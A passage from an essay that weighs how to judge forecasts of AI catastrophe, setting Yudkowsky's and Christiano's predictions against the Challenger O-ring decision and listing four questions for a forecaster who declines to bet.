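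Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* also objects to the evidence, saying that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the matter as open, which seems more accurate. Nobody has settled whether AI's motives will be alien, but researchers can investigate the question.

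### Four questions for a forecaster who abstains

The first question is whether the forecaster claims past successes. Yudkowsky said that events had supported his view and that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people who think like Christiano, so Christiano was entitled to ask what Yudkowsky had expected and how strongly. The Thiokol engineers, by contrast, did not say that 24 safe flights had proved them right.

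A reader can also ask whether the mechanism operates anywhere that people can observe it. After the Challenger disaster, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman squeezed a piece of the rubber seal in a clamp, dipped it in iced water and showed that it didn't spring back. Part of Yudkowsky's mechanism is observable too, since METR has begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2021 Yudkowsky estimated roughly that doubling the hardware might be worth about three months of progress, while Christiano guessed about a year. If those rates held, better software would be worth a 16-fold increase in computing power each year on Yudkowsky's figure and a twofold increase on Christiano's. Yudkowsky was more confident about the final phase, but he expected software's advantage to be visible earlier, so the two could have bet on this difference, though they didn't.

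The other part of Yudkowsky's mechanism, a core of general intelligence that an AI suddenly acquires, is much harder to observe. Christiano asked whether graphs of performance against model size would look distinctive as AI reached this core. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't much contradict his view if the decisive technology at first made no big jump on existing tasks and improved much faster on some unpopular ones. That may be how it would happen, but then we couldn't use the usual graphs to tell whether the core exists.

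The third question is whether the forecaster has named signs that would count against the theory. Yudkowsky named several, such as a car company preparing to build a factory that could copy itself. He also thought there were many things AI would probably be unable to do before the end, and said that if he was wrong about more than half of them, it might be a bad sign for him. A list of those things would have been useful, but he didn't write one. Most of his signs also lacked dates, so their absence never counts in anyone's favour.

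Finally, the forecaster's confidence should match the evidence. One critic put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. Moving from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, which takes evidence that is 16 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If a theory predicts the same near future as its rivals, near-term events can't provide that evidence, so it has to come from arguments about facts that everyone already knows. Recommending caution requires much less confidence. The Thiokol engineers didn't need to be sure that *Challenger* would be lost to be right that it shouldn't launch. If a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as a delay that prevents it, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is enough to justify waiting.
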